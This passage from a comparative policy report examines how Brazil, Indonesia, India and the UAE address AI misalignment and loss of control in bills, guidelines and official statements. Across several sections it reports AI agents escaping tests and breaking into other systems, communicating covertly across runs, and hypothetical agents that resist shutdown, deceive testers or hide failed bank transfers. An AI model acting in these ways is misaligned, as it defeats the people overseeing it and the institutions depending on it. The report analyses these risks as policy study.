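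In Brazil, developers of general-purpose and generative AI would also have to assess their systems for potential systemic risk before release. The Senate made this assessment voluntary for most AI systems but kept it compulsory for these. It must consider reasonably expected uses and the bill's criteria for high-risk AI. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, university admissions, medical diagnosis, policing and border control. It does not include helping someone grow a virus, and most companies would not call that an expected use of a chatbot.

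A lawyer could argue convincingly that a pandemic would violate the rights to life and health, which Brazil's constitution protects, so the Brazilian definition doesn't exclude catastrophes. A regulator could probably include biological weapons without changing the law. But the developer makes the first assessment, and nothing in the definition would prompt it to look for this danger.

If the developer found a systemic risk, it would have to describe the model, document its tests and record any risks it could not remove. It would also have to publish a summary of the training data and design the system to use less energy. The bill doesn't require adversarial tests or set a limit on remaining risk. A separate article requires developers of generative AI to mitigate foreseeable risks, but only those to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information, freedom of expression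 and access to information. A company could comply in good faith by thoroughly documenting risks of discrimination and disinformation, yet never check whether its model behaves differently when it is being tested.

The Brazilian definition is wider than the European one in one respect. It has no threshold for computing power, so a modest Portuguese-language chatbot could count as a systemic risk if millions of people relied on it for advice about welfare benefits, though it almost certainly wouldn't under the EU Act. For Brazilians, harm from such a chatbot may well be more likely than harm from a frontier model, and the Senate's wording would let the authorities deal with it.

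Penalties include fines of up to 50 million reais per offence or up to 2 per cent of a company's turnover in Brazil. The largest developers could easily pay these fines, but they would have more to fear from another penalty, which would allow the authorities to suspend a system's development, supply or operation.

None of this would apply while a developer was researching and testing a system before putting it on the market. The EU Act has a similar exemption, and neither exemption covers tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents got into other systems during training and internal tests, so Brazilian lawyers would first have to argue about whether an internal test becomes a test in real-world conditions when the agent escapes.

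### Human control elsewhere in the bill

None of the bill's thirty definitions covers misalignment or loss of control. Its rules on human oversight of high-risk AI come closer. Overseers must be able to understand and interpret the system, make decisions and intervene, and they should give priority to irreversible risks. The stated purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to the rights and freedoms of the people affected. Overriding a biased benefits decision clearly fits that purpose. Shutting down an agent that is resisting shutdown might fit too, but the drafters show no sign of having considered this.

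Operators are exempt from the human oversight requirement if oversight is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided they take effective alternative measures. In the 2023 draft, the comparable exemption, for human review of a decision, applied only when review was impossible. That draft also required a human to make the final decision where the effects might be irreversible or lives might be at risk. The later exemption raises a concern about passive loss of control, because operators could argue that a system is too fast or complex to oversee without disproportionate effort.

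The bill deals with opacity more directly. Regulators may add new uses to the high-risk list if a system's lack of transparency makes it significantly harder to control or supervise. The 2023 draft already included this criterion, which describes part of how passive loss of control happens, though without using the term. Another criterion is "systemic" potential for harm. The bill gives cybersecurity as an example, although its definition of systemic risk doesn't mention it.

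Companies would have to report serious incidents, including risks to life, interruptions to critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. The rule depends on the damage, not the cause, so it would cover a misaligned agent that shut down a power grid but not one that deceived its testers and did no damage. The duty wouldn't start until the sector's regulator had set a deadline and decided what counts as serious.

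The bill would ban AI in autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. But it exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence, so the ban would do little to stop the armed forces from using such weapons. The ban might apply to the police.

Developers would also have to take measures to prevent others from using their systems for the prohibited purposes, one of which is producing child sexual abuse material. A rule like this, which requires developers to guard against misuse, is the kind needed to address CBRN uplift, but the list of prohibited purposes does not include chemical or biological weapons. Adding them would take one line, a much smaller change than rewriting the definition of systemic risk.

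### Rules already in force

Judicial bodies made two of Brazil's most important binding rules on AI. In March 2025, the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees court administration, adopted Resolution 615, which governs how courts develop and use AI, including language models. Judges may use these tools for support but remain responsible for their decisions. The resolution also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

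The resolution addresses bias, invented citations and judges who trust a draft too much. The last is a small-scale version of passive loss of control. The incident rule might also reveal a misaligned system if court staff noticed that something was wrong. But the duties fall on the courts, so a company in California that trained the underlying model would not have to test it differently.

The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) has rules on the misuse of synthetic campaign material, which applied to the October 2026 general election. Campaigns must label content they make or alter with AI, and they may not use deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) contrasted the legal vacuum left by the delayed bill with what it called the court's immediate and severe demands on companies.

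Deputies may add rules for consumers. In June 2026 a Chamber committee approved a separate bill on transparency, human review of automated decisions, data deletion and discrimination audits, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). This bill also concerns how companies use AI on people.

### The national strategy and the national plan

The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation published Brazil's national AI strategy in April 2021, four months before Turkey's first strategy. It draws on the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI. Like the Turkish strategy, it predates the summits, so the absence of summit vocabulary doesn't mean much. It puts no duties on developers.

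The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan is a better test, because the government presented it in July 2024 and published the final version in June 2025. It has a budget of about 23 billion reais over several years and five main headings: infrastructure, training, public services, business innovation, and support for regulation and governance. No heading mentions a frontier risk. Business innovation receives more than half of the budget, while regulation and governance receive roughly 100 million reais, or less than 0.5 per cent.

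A single action might still concern the safety of advanced models, and safety research is cheap compared with a supercomputer, so the budget is imperfect evidence. It does show that the plan is mainly meant to give Brazil more AI of its own. The plan assigns work to public bodies and makes no demands on the companies that build frontier models.

### Commentary from civil society and universities

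The organisations that campaigned for a stronger bill mostly wanted more protection for rights. Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy group, proposed new wording for the bill in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). It left the definition of systemic risk unchanged and added a definition of vulnerable groups, a right to refuse the use of personal data for training AI, and a principle of technological sovereignty and autonomy, for which it cited a statement by the BRICS countries, among other sources. It also wanted the national defence exemption to respect due process and the law's principles.

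This group is well informed and was writing almost two years after Bletchley, so it could have asked for the European definition if it thought the Brazilian one too narrow. Most likely it saw no problem, because the Brazilian definition is based on fundamental rights and the group works on them.

Several of the bill's prohibitions apply only to systems built "with the purpose of" causing some harm, such as inducing people to behave dangerously. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, wants to delete those words, arguing that intent is subjective and hard to prove and that the law should target the harmful effect. The change could matter more for misalignment than the coalition may have intended. If a chatbot learned to manipulate its users because manipulation keeps them talking, and nobody at the company intended this, the present wording would probably not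 apply. Without the words about purpose, the prohibition could cover such a system.

In an earlier technical note on the bill, the coalition warned that generative AI could bring disinformation, discriminatory bias and a decline in human autonomy and critical thinking (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2023). The last concern overlaps with passive loss of control, as does the Turkish intelligence academy's warning about excessive trust. Among business critics, the article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios argued instead that a law meant to provide predictability could do the opposite if deputies kept the text as it was.

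Some Brazilian academics do use the vocabulary of frontier AI risk. André de Carvalho, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, was Brazil's nominee to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. The Brazilian philosopher Nicholas Kluge Corrêa wrote his doctoral thesis on value alignment, which he treats as the philosophical and technical problem of expressing human goals so that an artificial system can follow them without harmful side effects. Treating this core case of misalignment as a research problem implies that it deserves serious attention, but not that Congress should put catastrophe ahead of discrimination. Corrêa wrote in English for an international field, which may be one reason this work has left so little trace in a debate that lawyers conduct in Portuguese.

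### *Segurança*, *alinhamento* and the headlines

Portuguese, like Turkish, uses the same word for safety and security, *segurança*. The Senate text uses it in the phrases for public policing, cybersecurity and the safety devices of a power grid. *Segurança jurídica* means legal certainty, which is what businesses want from the bill. Article 17 requires companies to guarantee the *segurança* of their systems, which a regulator could read as protection against hackers, protection of the public, or both. Senado Notícias' *Inteligência artificial* (2026) reports that in July 2026 senators were considering a caucus on AI, data protection and *Segurança Digital*, where the surrounding words suggest that *segurança* means security.

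*Alinhamento* is the technical word for alignment, but it is also an everyday word for agreement. In Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, the *alinhamento* required for a vote on AI regulation is agreement between the Chamber and the Senate. Data Privacy Brasil uses the related adjective for AI that serves the public interest, and in the same passage describes control over the life cycle of AI systems as a way to prevent bias and abuse. Talk of alignment and control is common in the Brazilian debate, but almost none of it is about models acting against their developers' wishes.

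The Portuguese terms for the dangers, *perda de controle* (loss of control) and *desalinhamento* (misalignment), also have ordinary meanings. Brazilians commonly use the first for drivers who crash and the second for a car's wheels. Neither term appears in the headlines or opening summaries of eight news items from 2026 on the bill and related proposals, from outlets including Correio do Povo, Startupi and TeleSíntese. Three were about delays to the vote and two about the digital economy. One of those two, Sobreira's *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (2026), reported that the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, wanted priority for a bill on data centres. In the other, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026), Ribeiro warned during the election campaign that Brazil must not miss its opportunity.

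Eight items are a small sample, and political reporters write about votes. *Perda de controle* (loss of control) in its technical sense is more likely to appear in coverage of OpenAI's agents on the technology pages of Brazilian news outlets. But deputies and their staff follow political coverage closely, and the risk that came up most often in these items was that Brazil would regulate too late, regulate badly or lose investment.

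## Indonesia: from AI ethics to autonomous agents

Indonesia is further from an AI law than Brazil is. In mid-November 2026 its parliament was still discussing whether to schedule an AI bill, and President Prabowo Subianto had apparently signed neither of two long-promised regulations. Yet Indonesian officials have come closer than Turkish or Brazilian ones to describing AI that acts on its own. In August and September, Nezar Patria, the deputy minister of communication and digital affairs, warned about AI agents that make decisions nobody has reviewed. In November, when attackers were using such agents, he said he was waiting for the cybersecurity agency to say what to do.

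### Ethics before agents

The state technology agency BPPT published the National AI Strategy 2020–2045 in August 2020, three years before Bletchley and before Turkey or Brazil had a national strategy. It covers ethics and policy, talent, data and infrastructure, and industrial research, and it ties AI ethics to Pancasila, the five founding principles of the Indonesian state. The strategy spans 25 years, but in September 2026 Nezar argued that even a ten-year policy would be too slow to change, according to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026). The new roadmap runs only from 2026 to 2029.

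A ministerial circular on AI ethics from December 2023 is more informative, because it came less than seven weeks after Bletchley. It asks companies and other operators of electronic systems to respect values such as inclusivity, humanity, security and transparency. It also asks them not to let AI set policy or make decisions on matters that concern humanity. If followed literally, this second request would prevent much passive loss of control, but not active loss of control. The circular is soft law, so a company that ignored it would face legal consequences only if it also broke another law.

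In August 2025 the communications ministry, by then known as Komdigi, published a white paper on the national AI roadmap and invited comments. The white paper laid the groundwork for two presidential regulations, one on the roadmap and one on AI ethics. Neither it nor the two earlier texts create an enforceable duty to test models for misalignment, so any such duty will have to come from the regulations if Indonesia is to have one soon.

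### Two regulations without a signature

The regulations have been nearly ready for some time. Earlier target dates had already passed when the minister, Meutya Hafid, stressed the urgency of specific AI rules in June 2026 (Antara News, *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia*, 2026). Later that month the ministry sent both drafts to the State Secretariat, which handles documents for the president. *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) described the drafts as setting broad principles while seeking investment in talent and infrastructure.

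In July the government was still preparing the rules, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026). On 20 October it was still preparing them, and ten days later Nezar's ministry was "formulating" the roadmap and the ethics guidelines, in the words of Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026). Until they are ready, the government relies on its law on electronic information and transactions and on a 2022 law protecting personal data. Nothing in the November coverage suggests that Prabowo had signed. (Officials have sometimes spoken of one regulation covering both subjects, so even the number may change.)

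If signed, the long-awaited presidential regulation could instruct ministries and set requirements, but it could not make ignoring them a crime. Indonesian law allows criminal penalties only in statutes and regional regulations.

### What officials said about agents

In June the ministry was presenting regulation largely as a way to boost productive use of AI, judging by Antara News' *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology* (2026). By August the emphasis had shifted to risk. In *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems*, Kurniawan (2026) reported a conference speech by Nezar, who said that a person can review generative AI's text or recommendations before acting on them. But a mistake by agentic AI is "no longer a typo you can edit", he said, because agentic AI starts transactions and deals with outside systems by itself.

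The regulation Nezar described would require AI to support human judgement rather than replace it, especially in high-impact decisions. Systems that affect the public would need meaningful human oversight and explainable, auditable algorithms. Obligations would rise with risk. High-risk applications would need risk assessments from the design stage onward, disclosures about the model, notices to users and labels on AI-generated content. Health care and finance would have further safeguards.

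The State Secretariat had held the drafts since June. Unless the ministry rewrote them afterwards, Nezar was describing an existing text in new terms, and agents may be less prominent in the regulation than in his speech.

His argument in August was mainly about malfunction, such as an agent paying the wrong person. This isn't loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it, because someone can still switch the agent off, even if too late to recover the money. But the argument does explain why checks designed for chatbots fail with agents, so a ministry that follows it would understand part of the problem.

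Nezar went further on 10 September, when Prayoga (2026), in *Agentic AI Bisa Ambil Keputusan Sendiri, Wamen Komdigi Nezar Ingatkan Kendali Manusia*, quoted him as saying that agentic AI can build its own reasoning and make decisions *tanpa kita ketahui* (without our knowing). He asked whether humans were still in the process. His example was an agent that arranges a trip by choosing the tickets, booking the hotel, corresponding with the companies and paying. Two AI systems dealing with each other can coordinate and decide without a person stepping in at each stage.

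This is passive loss of control, though Nezar did not call it that. He attributed it to delegation, saying that agents can make decisions if we give them the authority. But delegation does not explain why agents would exceed the authority they were given, and OpenAI's agents went well beyond theirs.

A week later, explaining why the roadmap is short, he remarked that generative AI had produced unimaginable consequences, "even for its own developers". The remark is not evidence that he had misalignment in mind, since developers can also fail to foresee what people will do with a model that works as designed.

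At the end of October he turned to banks, where he said an agent's error could be "fatal". He feared large losses and what Antara News translated as systemic economic chaos. "Systemic" here has its usual meaning in banking, a failure that spreads from one institution to the rest, which differs from both the EU's and Brazil's definitions of systemic risk.

If an Indonesian bank let an agent built on an American model make transfers, then under the rules Nezar described, the bank would assess the risks during design, keep a person able to intervene, and make the agent's decisions open to audit. These steps would probably catch an agent that misread account numbers, but one that had learned to hide failed transfers would be harder to catch, because the person overseeing it might depend on its reports. Auditors could still expose it by comparing those reports with the bank's records.

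The American developer would know most about how the model behaves, but Nezar did not specify whether the duty to disclose would apply to the developer. He said the real challenge lay partly in how organisations define the limits of AI, which puts most of the burden on the bank. The framework looks like a set of rules on how organisations use AI, with some disclosure about the models themselves.

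His minister has addressed developers more directly. On 7 October Meutya supported "safety by design", meaning developers should take the time to build in security and ethical measures from the start. She did not want to slow down AI itself, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges 'safety by design' in global AI development* (2026). The idea suits a model-level rule, though she proposed none. She also briefed the press that day on Indonesia's regulation protecting children online, a field where "safety by design" is a stock phrase, so she may have had no particular theory of frontier risk in mind.

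The same article mentions AI systems acting beyond their developers' control, automated cyber weapons and guidance on assembling hazardous materials. These risks make up most of the frontier agenda, and the last is close to CBRN uplift. But the reporters added them as background and attributed them to industry leaders, ethicists and experts, so someone reading quickly could easily think that Meutya herself had warned about alignment.

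### Agents as attackers

On 10 November, Nezar spoke to the press about a wave of cyberattacks. He said attackers around the world were using agentic AI, which he called a new model of attack (Almira, 2026, *Komdigi dan BSSN Siapkan Langkah Atasi Lonjakan Serangan Siber*). He added that protecting digital infrastructure was the job of BSSN, the national cyber and crypto agency, and that Komdigi was waiting for its advice.

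BSSN had issued a security advisory two days earlier. Komdigi followed it with three letters, one each to users of the national data centre and government cloud, officials responsible for government domain names, and operators of public electronic systems. The ministry asked them to strengthen their systems, monitor their networks, check for vulnerabilities and prepare for incidents. The possible attacks included floods of traffic that block a service, defaced websites, hijacked web addresses and phishing. These types of attack all predate AI agents, and the ministry had not verified the threat.

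BSSN had already encountered AI as a source of security problems. In October it called for stronger defences during the emergency over PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in software used by a large share of the world's websites (Juwita, 2026, *Cybersecurity agency urges stronger defenses as AI exposes new vulnerabilities*). Its head, Nugroho Sulistyo Budi, described agentic AI as both an opportunity and a challenge for cybersecurity (Setyadi, 2026, *Hadapi Ancaman Siber, BSSN Bangun Kolaborasi Asean-Jepang*).

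The dates don really support the conclusion that Indonesian officials received the idea of loss of control in August and had turned it into cybercrime by November. Nezar was still warning about errors by a bank's own agents on 30 October. On 17 November, a week after his press conference, Prabowo told a meeting of Southeast Asian leaders and Japan that AI needed "real and effective" human control (Putra, 2026, *Di KTT ASEAN-Jepang, Prabowo Tekankan AI Harus dalam Kendali Manusia*). CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) also reported that Komdigi was preparing regulation alongside its work with BSSN, so officials had not reduced the subject to network defence.

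Officials worried that a bank's own agent might do something nobody at the bank had checked, and that a criminal might send an agent to attack the bank. The second case is misuse, and cybersecurity was a reasonable response to it.

None of these statements covers an agent that attacks the bank without being told to. OpenAI's agents had done roughly that to Hugging Face a few months earlier. If it happened to an Indonesian bank, the case would probably go to BSSN, whose staff would fix the vulnerability and restore the service. They would have no obvious reason to ask whether a person had ordered the attack, and Komdigi's November advice did not suggest that they should. So Indonesian officials have kept the substance of passive loss of control, though no enforceable duty backs it yet, and have mostly dropped active loss of control.

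### What Indonesian readers could learn

The press kept covering the subject. In September the national daily Republika reported a warning from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. *Godfather AI Peringatkan Manusia Bisa Disingkirkan Mesin* (2026) states that AI need not hate people to treat them as an obstacle. This is the mechanism of misalignment, in which a system pursuing some other goal may remove whatever stands in its way. Republika tagged the article with the names of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

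Harian Jogja, a newspaper in Yogyakarta, gave regional readers similar material. Jumali's *AI Bisa Berkembang Sendiri, Peneliti Ungkap Risiko Besarnya* (2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind feared AI that improves itself and becomes hard to control. Seven weeks later, Jumali covered Alexandr Wang of Meta in *Alexandr Wang Peringatkan Risiko AI Supercerdas, Manusia Bisa Kehilangan Kendali* (2026). The headline includes the warning that humans could lose control (*kehilangan kendali*), and the summary includes *penyelarasan*, the Indonesian word for alignment.

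Most of these warnings came from people at foreign companies or universities. The Jakarta Post, an English-language daily, also printed *How to stop the AI-pocalypse* (2026), in which the Indian economist Kaushik Basu discusses industry leaders' fear that AI could end humanity. One exception is the Indonesian AI specialist Alva Erwin. CNN Indonesia's *AI Mau Direm, Pakar Ungkap Risiko Jika Laju Tak Terkendali* (2026) reported his view of existential risk and the case for slowing AI development to contain its harms. The article was tagged "AI Safety Institute Indonesia", but the tag doesn't establish whether such a body has official standing. Two weeks after the report, Meutya declined to endorse a slowdown.

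Two other Indonesian writers moved the discussion towards matters of state. Andi Widjajanto, a defence scholar and former head of the National Resilience Institute, wrote about frontier models that begin to run covert operations by themselves, which is close to active loss of control. His title, *When the pieces start playing themselves* (Widjajanto, 2026), continues with "AI in anarchy". In international relations, "anarchy" means a world with no authority above the state. In such a world, a government could mistake a runaway agent for a rival's attack.

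Ruddyard (2026), in *The real warning behind Guterres' AI alarm*, starts from a warning by the UN secretary-general but argues that the danger lies in the concentration of power. Febrian Ruddyard, a diplomat who became deputy planning minister in 2024, thinks Indonesia must build its own capability or remain a consumer. SETA made a similar case for Turkey. Officials at Komdigi agree. Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, one of its directors general, told the August conference that Indonesia did not want to be only a market, and Kurniawan reports plans for local models, computing infrastructure and talent. The plans also include critical minerals, which few countries that buy AI can offer.

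The "Jakarta Middle Way", an initiative introduced in June, belongs with this group. According to *Inisiasi Jakarta Middle Way AI di Perkenalkan* (2026), it seeks a balance between innovation, data sovereignty and the interests of society. A country could achieve that balance and still buy a misaligned model, because the initiative concerns who benefits from AI and who holds the data. Governments need some answer to those questions in any case.

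Officials had at least one adviser who knew the technical vocabulary. Hammam Riza led BPPT when it published the 2020 strategy, Indonesia's first AI policy. He also headed KORIKA, a body that brings government, universities and industry together on AI and supports the strategy's work. He was Indonesia's nominee to the advisory panel of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the main scientific review of frontier risks.

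### *Keamanan*, *keselamatan* and *kendali*

Indonesian has separate words for security and safety, which Turkish *güvenlik* and Portuguese *segurança* combine. *Keamanan* usually means security, as in the name of the UN Security Council. *Keselamatan* means safety from accidents and injury, as in workplace or patient safety. A careful writer could use *keamanan AI* for protecting a model against theft and *keselamatan AI* for preventing it from harming people.

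Few people distinguish *keamanan* (security) from *keselamatan* (safety) so carefully. *Keamanan* also covers food safety, and journalists often use it for AI safety. Jumali included phrases with both words among the search terms for his October article, as Republika did for its article on Hinton's warning. His later summary, on Wang, lists *keamanan* alongside alignment and human control, where an English writer would almost certainly write "safety". An official who promises *keamanan* may therefore be thinking of hackers or of the model itself. If a document used *keselamatan*, that would be better evidence that its drafters were thinking of harm from the system.

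That test doesn't work in Malay, which is closely related to Indonesian but uses *keselamatan* for security too. Cybersecurity is *keselamatan siber* in Malaysia and *keamanan siber* in Indonesia.

*Penyelarasan* and *otonom* (autonomous) also need context. Officials use *penyelarasan* for bringing policies or rules into line with each other. *Otonom* is a term from regional self-government, so searching Indonesian law for it returns many references to provinces and districts. When Nezar talks about autonomous AI, he tends to use the English term "agentic AI".

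*Kendali*, which originally meant a horse's rein, is the ordinary word for control, and in 2026 Indonesians applied it to several things.

| Phrase | Where it appears | What people should control |
|---|---|---|
| *kendali manusia yang nyata dan efektif* (real and effective human control) | Prabowo, quoted by Putra | the use of AI |
| *dalam kendali Indonesia* (under Indonesian control) | Meutya's position in October | the development of AI, by Indonesia |
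| *laju tak terkendali* (uncontrolled pace) | headline in CNN Indonesia | the speed of AI development |
| *kehilangan kendali* (losing control) | headline by Jumali | superintelligent AI |

Only the last refers to loss of control in the technical sense. Meutya's phrase, reported in *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (Wicaksono, 2026), is about national autonomy. Prabowo's is closer to the technical sense. Putra, the reporter, explained it by saying that oversight is needed so that the technology does not slip out of control (*lepas kendali*), but that wording is Putra's own. In the sentence Putra quoted, the president asked for safe use under human control, then talked about digital trade and small businesses. He may have meant an agent that ignores instructions, or only a clerk who trusts the software too much.

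### From decree to statute

In September the Jakarta Post's editorial board argued in *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) that executive orders and administrative decrees alone were "fundamentally insufficient" for such a consequential technology. The editorial appeared alongside *When AI stops asking permission* (2026), an essay in which Tariq Malik called for protective layers around AI agents rather than lectures about good behaviour. Such layers are meant to stop an agent that misbehaves, so they would be useful even if researchers never solved alignment.

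Komdigi doesn't regard the presidential regulation as the last word either, and plans to draft a comprehensive AI law afterwards. Parliament may get there separately. On 17 November Dave Laksono, a deputy chair of its Commission I, asked the legislation body to put an AI bill on the programme for 2027. He said that Indonesia was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore, according to Putra's *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (2026). (That report calls AI *kecerdasan artifisial*, while CNN Indonesia's *Komisi I Usul RUU AI Masuk Prolegnas di DPR* (2026) calls it *akal imitasi*, roughly "imitation mind", which keeps the English initials. Anyone following the bill will have to search for both.)

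Bob Hasan, who chairs the legislation body, was open to the idea provided the bill had an academic draft, the study that sets out the reasons for an Indonesian law. Without one, the bill would go on the medium-term list. Commission I is still working on a cyber security and resilience bill. If that bill passes first, Indonesia will have a law on attacks by AI agents before it has one on the agents themselves, and officials will have another reason to treat an escaped agent as a cyber incident.

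Malaysia's example could have the opposite effect. Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reports that the country's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, has said its AI governance bill responds to the possibility of AI systems acting against human instructions and avoiding shutdown. The article therefore describes active loss of control in a language most Indonesians can follow. Dave did not mention this part of the bill when he cited Malaysia as a country that was ahead, but whoever writes the academic draft will probably read it.

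## India and the United Arab Emirates: loss of control in official guidance

India and the UAE have each put a version of the idea that AI could slip out of human control into an official, non-binding document. In Indonesia, the idea appeared mainly in speeches and newspapers. Indian officials devote a short passage to "loss of control". Emirati officials don't use the phrase, but in 2022 they wrote that AI should be unable to hurt or deceive people on its own, and that it should always be possible to shut down a harmful system in extreme cases.

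### India names the risk

MeitY, India's technology ministry, set up a committee in July 2025 to finish its guidance on AI. The chairman was Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras who had been India's nominee to the advisory panel of the first International AI Safety Report. MeitY published the resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that November. An endnote cites a report on loss-of-control incidents by RAND, an American research organisation, so the source of the idea of loss of control is unusually easy to trace.

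The committee named six main categories of risk. Loss of control is the fifth, and the harm the committee attached to it is disruption of public order and safety. (The fourth is "systemic risks", which here means disruption to the AI supply chain from market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation. That is different again from the EU's definition and Brazil's.)

The passage on mitigating loss of control takes up less than a page. It explains the danger only by saying that AI systems "can evolve in ways that are difficult to fully predict". The committee therefore kept the term "loss of control" but only part of the explanation of how it could happen, since an unpredictable system may still stop when told to and a misaligned one could predictably avoid being stopped.

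Its main remedy is to have, where appropriate, a "human in the loop" at critical decision points who can review, override or add to the AI's output before it causes harm. The committee recognised that this fails when a system is too fast, as in high-speed trading. For such systems it suggested circuit breakers, automated checks or limits built into the system. In critical sectors it also wanted regular monitoring and testing, audit trails and reporting protocols.

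The trading example illustrates passive loss of control, because humans lose control of the algorithm only because it acts too fast for them to intervene. The guidelines discuss active loss of control earlier, in a passage on future risks, where the committee warned that advanced AI systems may "create covert protocols" or work together in ways that cause a disruptive loss of control. Within months of that warning, OpenAI's agents were communicating across separate runs.

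Schwab and colleagues summarise the Indian rule as requiring human approval for autonomous critical actions. They also list the guidelines as one of only four provisions in their sample on controllability testing, which checks whether people can stop or override a system. The Indian wording is softer on both points. A person who can override a decision hasn't necessarily approved it, and a company could do "regular monitoring and testing" by measuring accuracy. Testing whether systems can be stopped would be sensible given the stated aim of keeping them within defined bounds, but the committee did not ask for that test by name.

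### Who in India would have to act

The committee ended the chapter by recommending more firmly that India require human oversight and other safeguards against loss of control, especially in critical infrastructure sectors. It did not say who should impose the requirement. It also thought that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage. It thought regulators should govern the applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, which for now rules out a requirement that applies to the models themselves.

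The last part of the guidelines advises companies to obey existing laws, adopt voluntary measures, handle complaints, publish transparency reports and explore technical tools for privacy and bias. Neither loss of control nor human oversight is on the list. The glossary does mention a human in the loop, but as a way to improve a system's performance and reliability.

The committee also advises regulators to give priority to "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless these are necessary. A regulator who followed this advice would probably start with deepfakes, which the committee called a growing menace. These priorities are defensible, but they make early action less likely on loss of control, a risk that may produce very little evidence until it is serious.

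The committee's proposed incident database could supply some of that evidence. Regulators and other authorised bodies would keep local databases that feed a national one. Companies could report their own incidents confidentially and without the threat of penalties, which makes sense because a company that expects a fine will keep an embarrassing failure to itself. But the guidelines don't oblige anyone to report to the database, so a company could still keep quiet.

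The database's usefulness also depends on what counts as an incident, which the guidelines define in two ways. In the main text, the committee used the OECD's definition, which requires an AI system to have led to actual harm. The glossary's definition also covers malfunctions and unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm. If staff at a bank had to cut the power to an AI agent that ignored a command to stop, and no money was lost, this would be an incident only under the glossary's definition. Such near misses would be some of the best evidence on loss of control, so the wider definition would make the database much more useful.

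India requires organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours to CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team. Schwab and colleagues note that the rule now covers attacks that use AI to exploit vulnerabilities. An AI agent that broke into a bank from outside would probably trigger it, but a bank's own agent that acted against instructions might not. Schwab and colleagues found five Indian reporting provisions, none of which applies to the company that built the model.

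The committee wanted India's AI Safety Institute to do much of the technical work, including testing AI systems, assessing risks, drafting standards and advising regulators. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute has no enforcement powers, so it could find that a model resists shutdown and still be unable to keep it off the market. The British, Canadian, German and Australian institutes also lack enforcement powers. The technical projects that the committee mentioned alongside the institute concern bias, privacy, explainability and making models forget data, but not resistance to shutdown.

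### What the Emirati guidelines prohibit

The UAE Government's *AI Ethics*, a set of principles and guidelines, dates from December 2022, eleven months before the Bletchley summit. One guideline is that AI systems should not be able to "autonomously hurt, destroy or deceive humans".

The sentence had already appeared in Dubai's own AI principles in January 2019, according to *Dubai, United Arab Emirates* (Song, 2023), a case study for a UN-backed initiative on smart cities. In April 2018, a committee of Britain's House of Lords had proposed that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people. This part of the vocabulary apparently reached the Gulf through ethics codes, years before the summits. Dubai's list also called for a plan for a future in which AI systems become increasingly intelligent, a subject that none of the eight principles in the federal document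 covers.

The prohibition covers what a system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. Read literally, it would exclude many AI agents, because a system that can write a persuasive email can also write a dishonest one. The word "autonomously" leaves some room for argument, and the drafters didn't define it. The points listed under the guideline concern manipulation, an arms race in autonomous weapons, corner-cutting on safety standards, and impartiality, and none of them explains how to check a model for deception.

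The guideline just before it is closer to the technical idea. It calls for AI systems to be controllable throughout their working lives, "to the extent permitted by technology", and for designated people to be able to override systems that significantly affect people's lives. The line about shutting down harmful AI in extreme cases comes later in the document, in an item on training parents, nurse practitioners and social workers to notice AI's influence on people. That item most likely refers to AI that manipulates its users rather than to a model that protects itself.

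Schwab and colleagues record 19 Emirati prohibitions, ten of which concern what a system can do. That share is unusually high, since their whole sample contains 24 prohibitions on capabilities and 90 on uses. India has only three of the 24. Prohibiting capabilities has an important advantage, because a developer can test for a capability before release, while the authorities can usually catch a prohibited use only after somebody has tried it. But the tester needs to know how much of the capability is too much, and none of the prohibitions in the sample sets a threshold.

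The ethics guidelines are non-binding and cover only systems that make or inform "significant decisions", meaning decisions that could have a large effect on people or society. The guideline on hurting and deceiving people doesn't specify who should comply with it. Elsewhere, the same chapter says that developers "should" make sure their systems cause no unintentional harm, and that operators should check how systems behave in unexpected situations and have a fallback plan.

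Developers or operators are also supposed to check their own systems against the guidelines, using a tool described in the UAE Government's *What is the self-assessment tool for?*. Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority went further and made the emirate's earlier ethics toolkit compulsory for all its AI systems. It used the self-assessment on 15 projects and found problems it had previously missed. But the toolkit's detailed guidance, as Song describes it, covers fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, while the sentence on hurting and deceiving people belongs to a separate principle on security.

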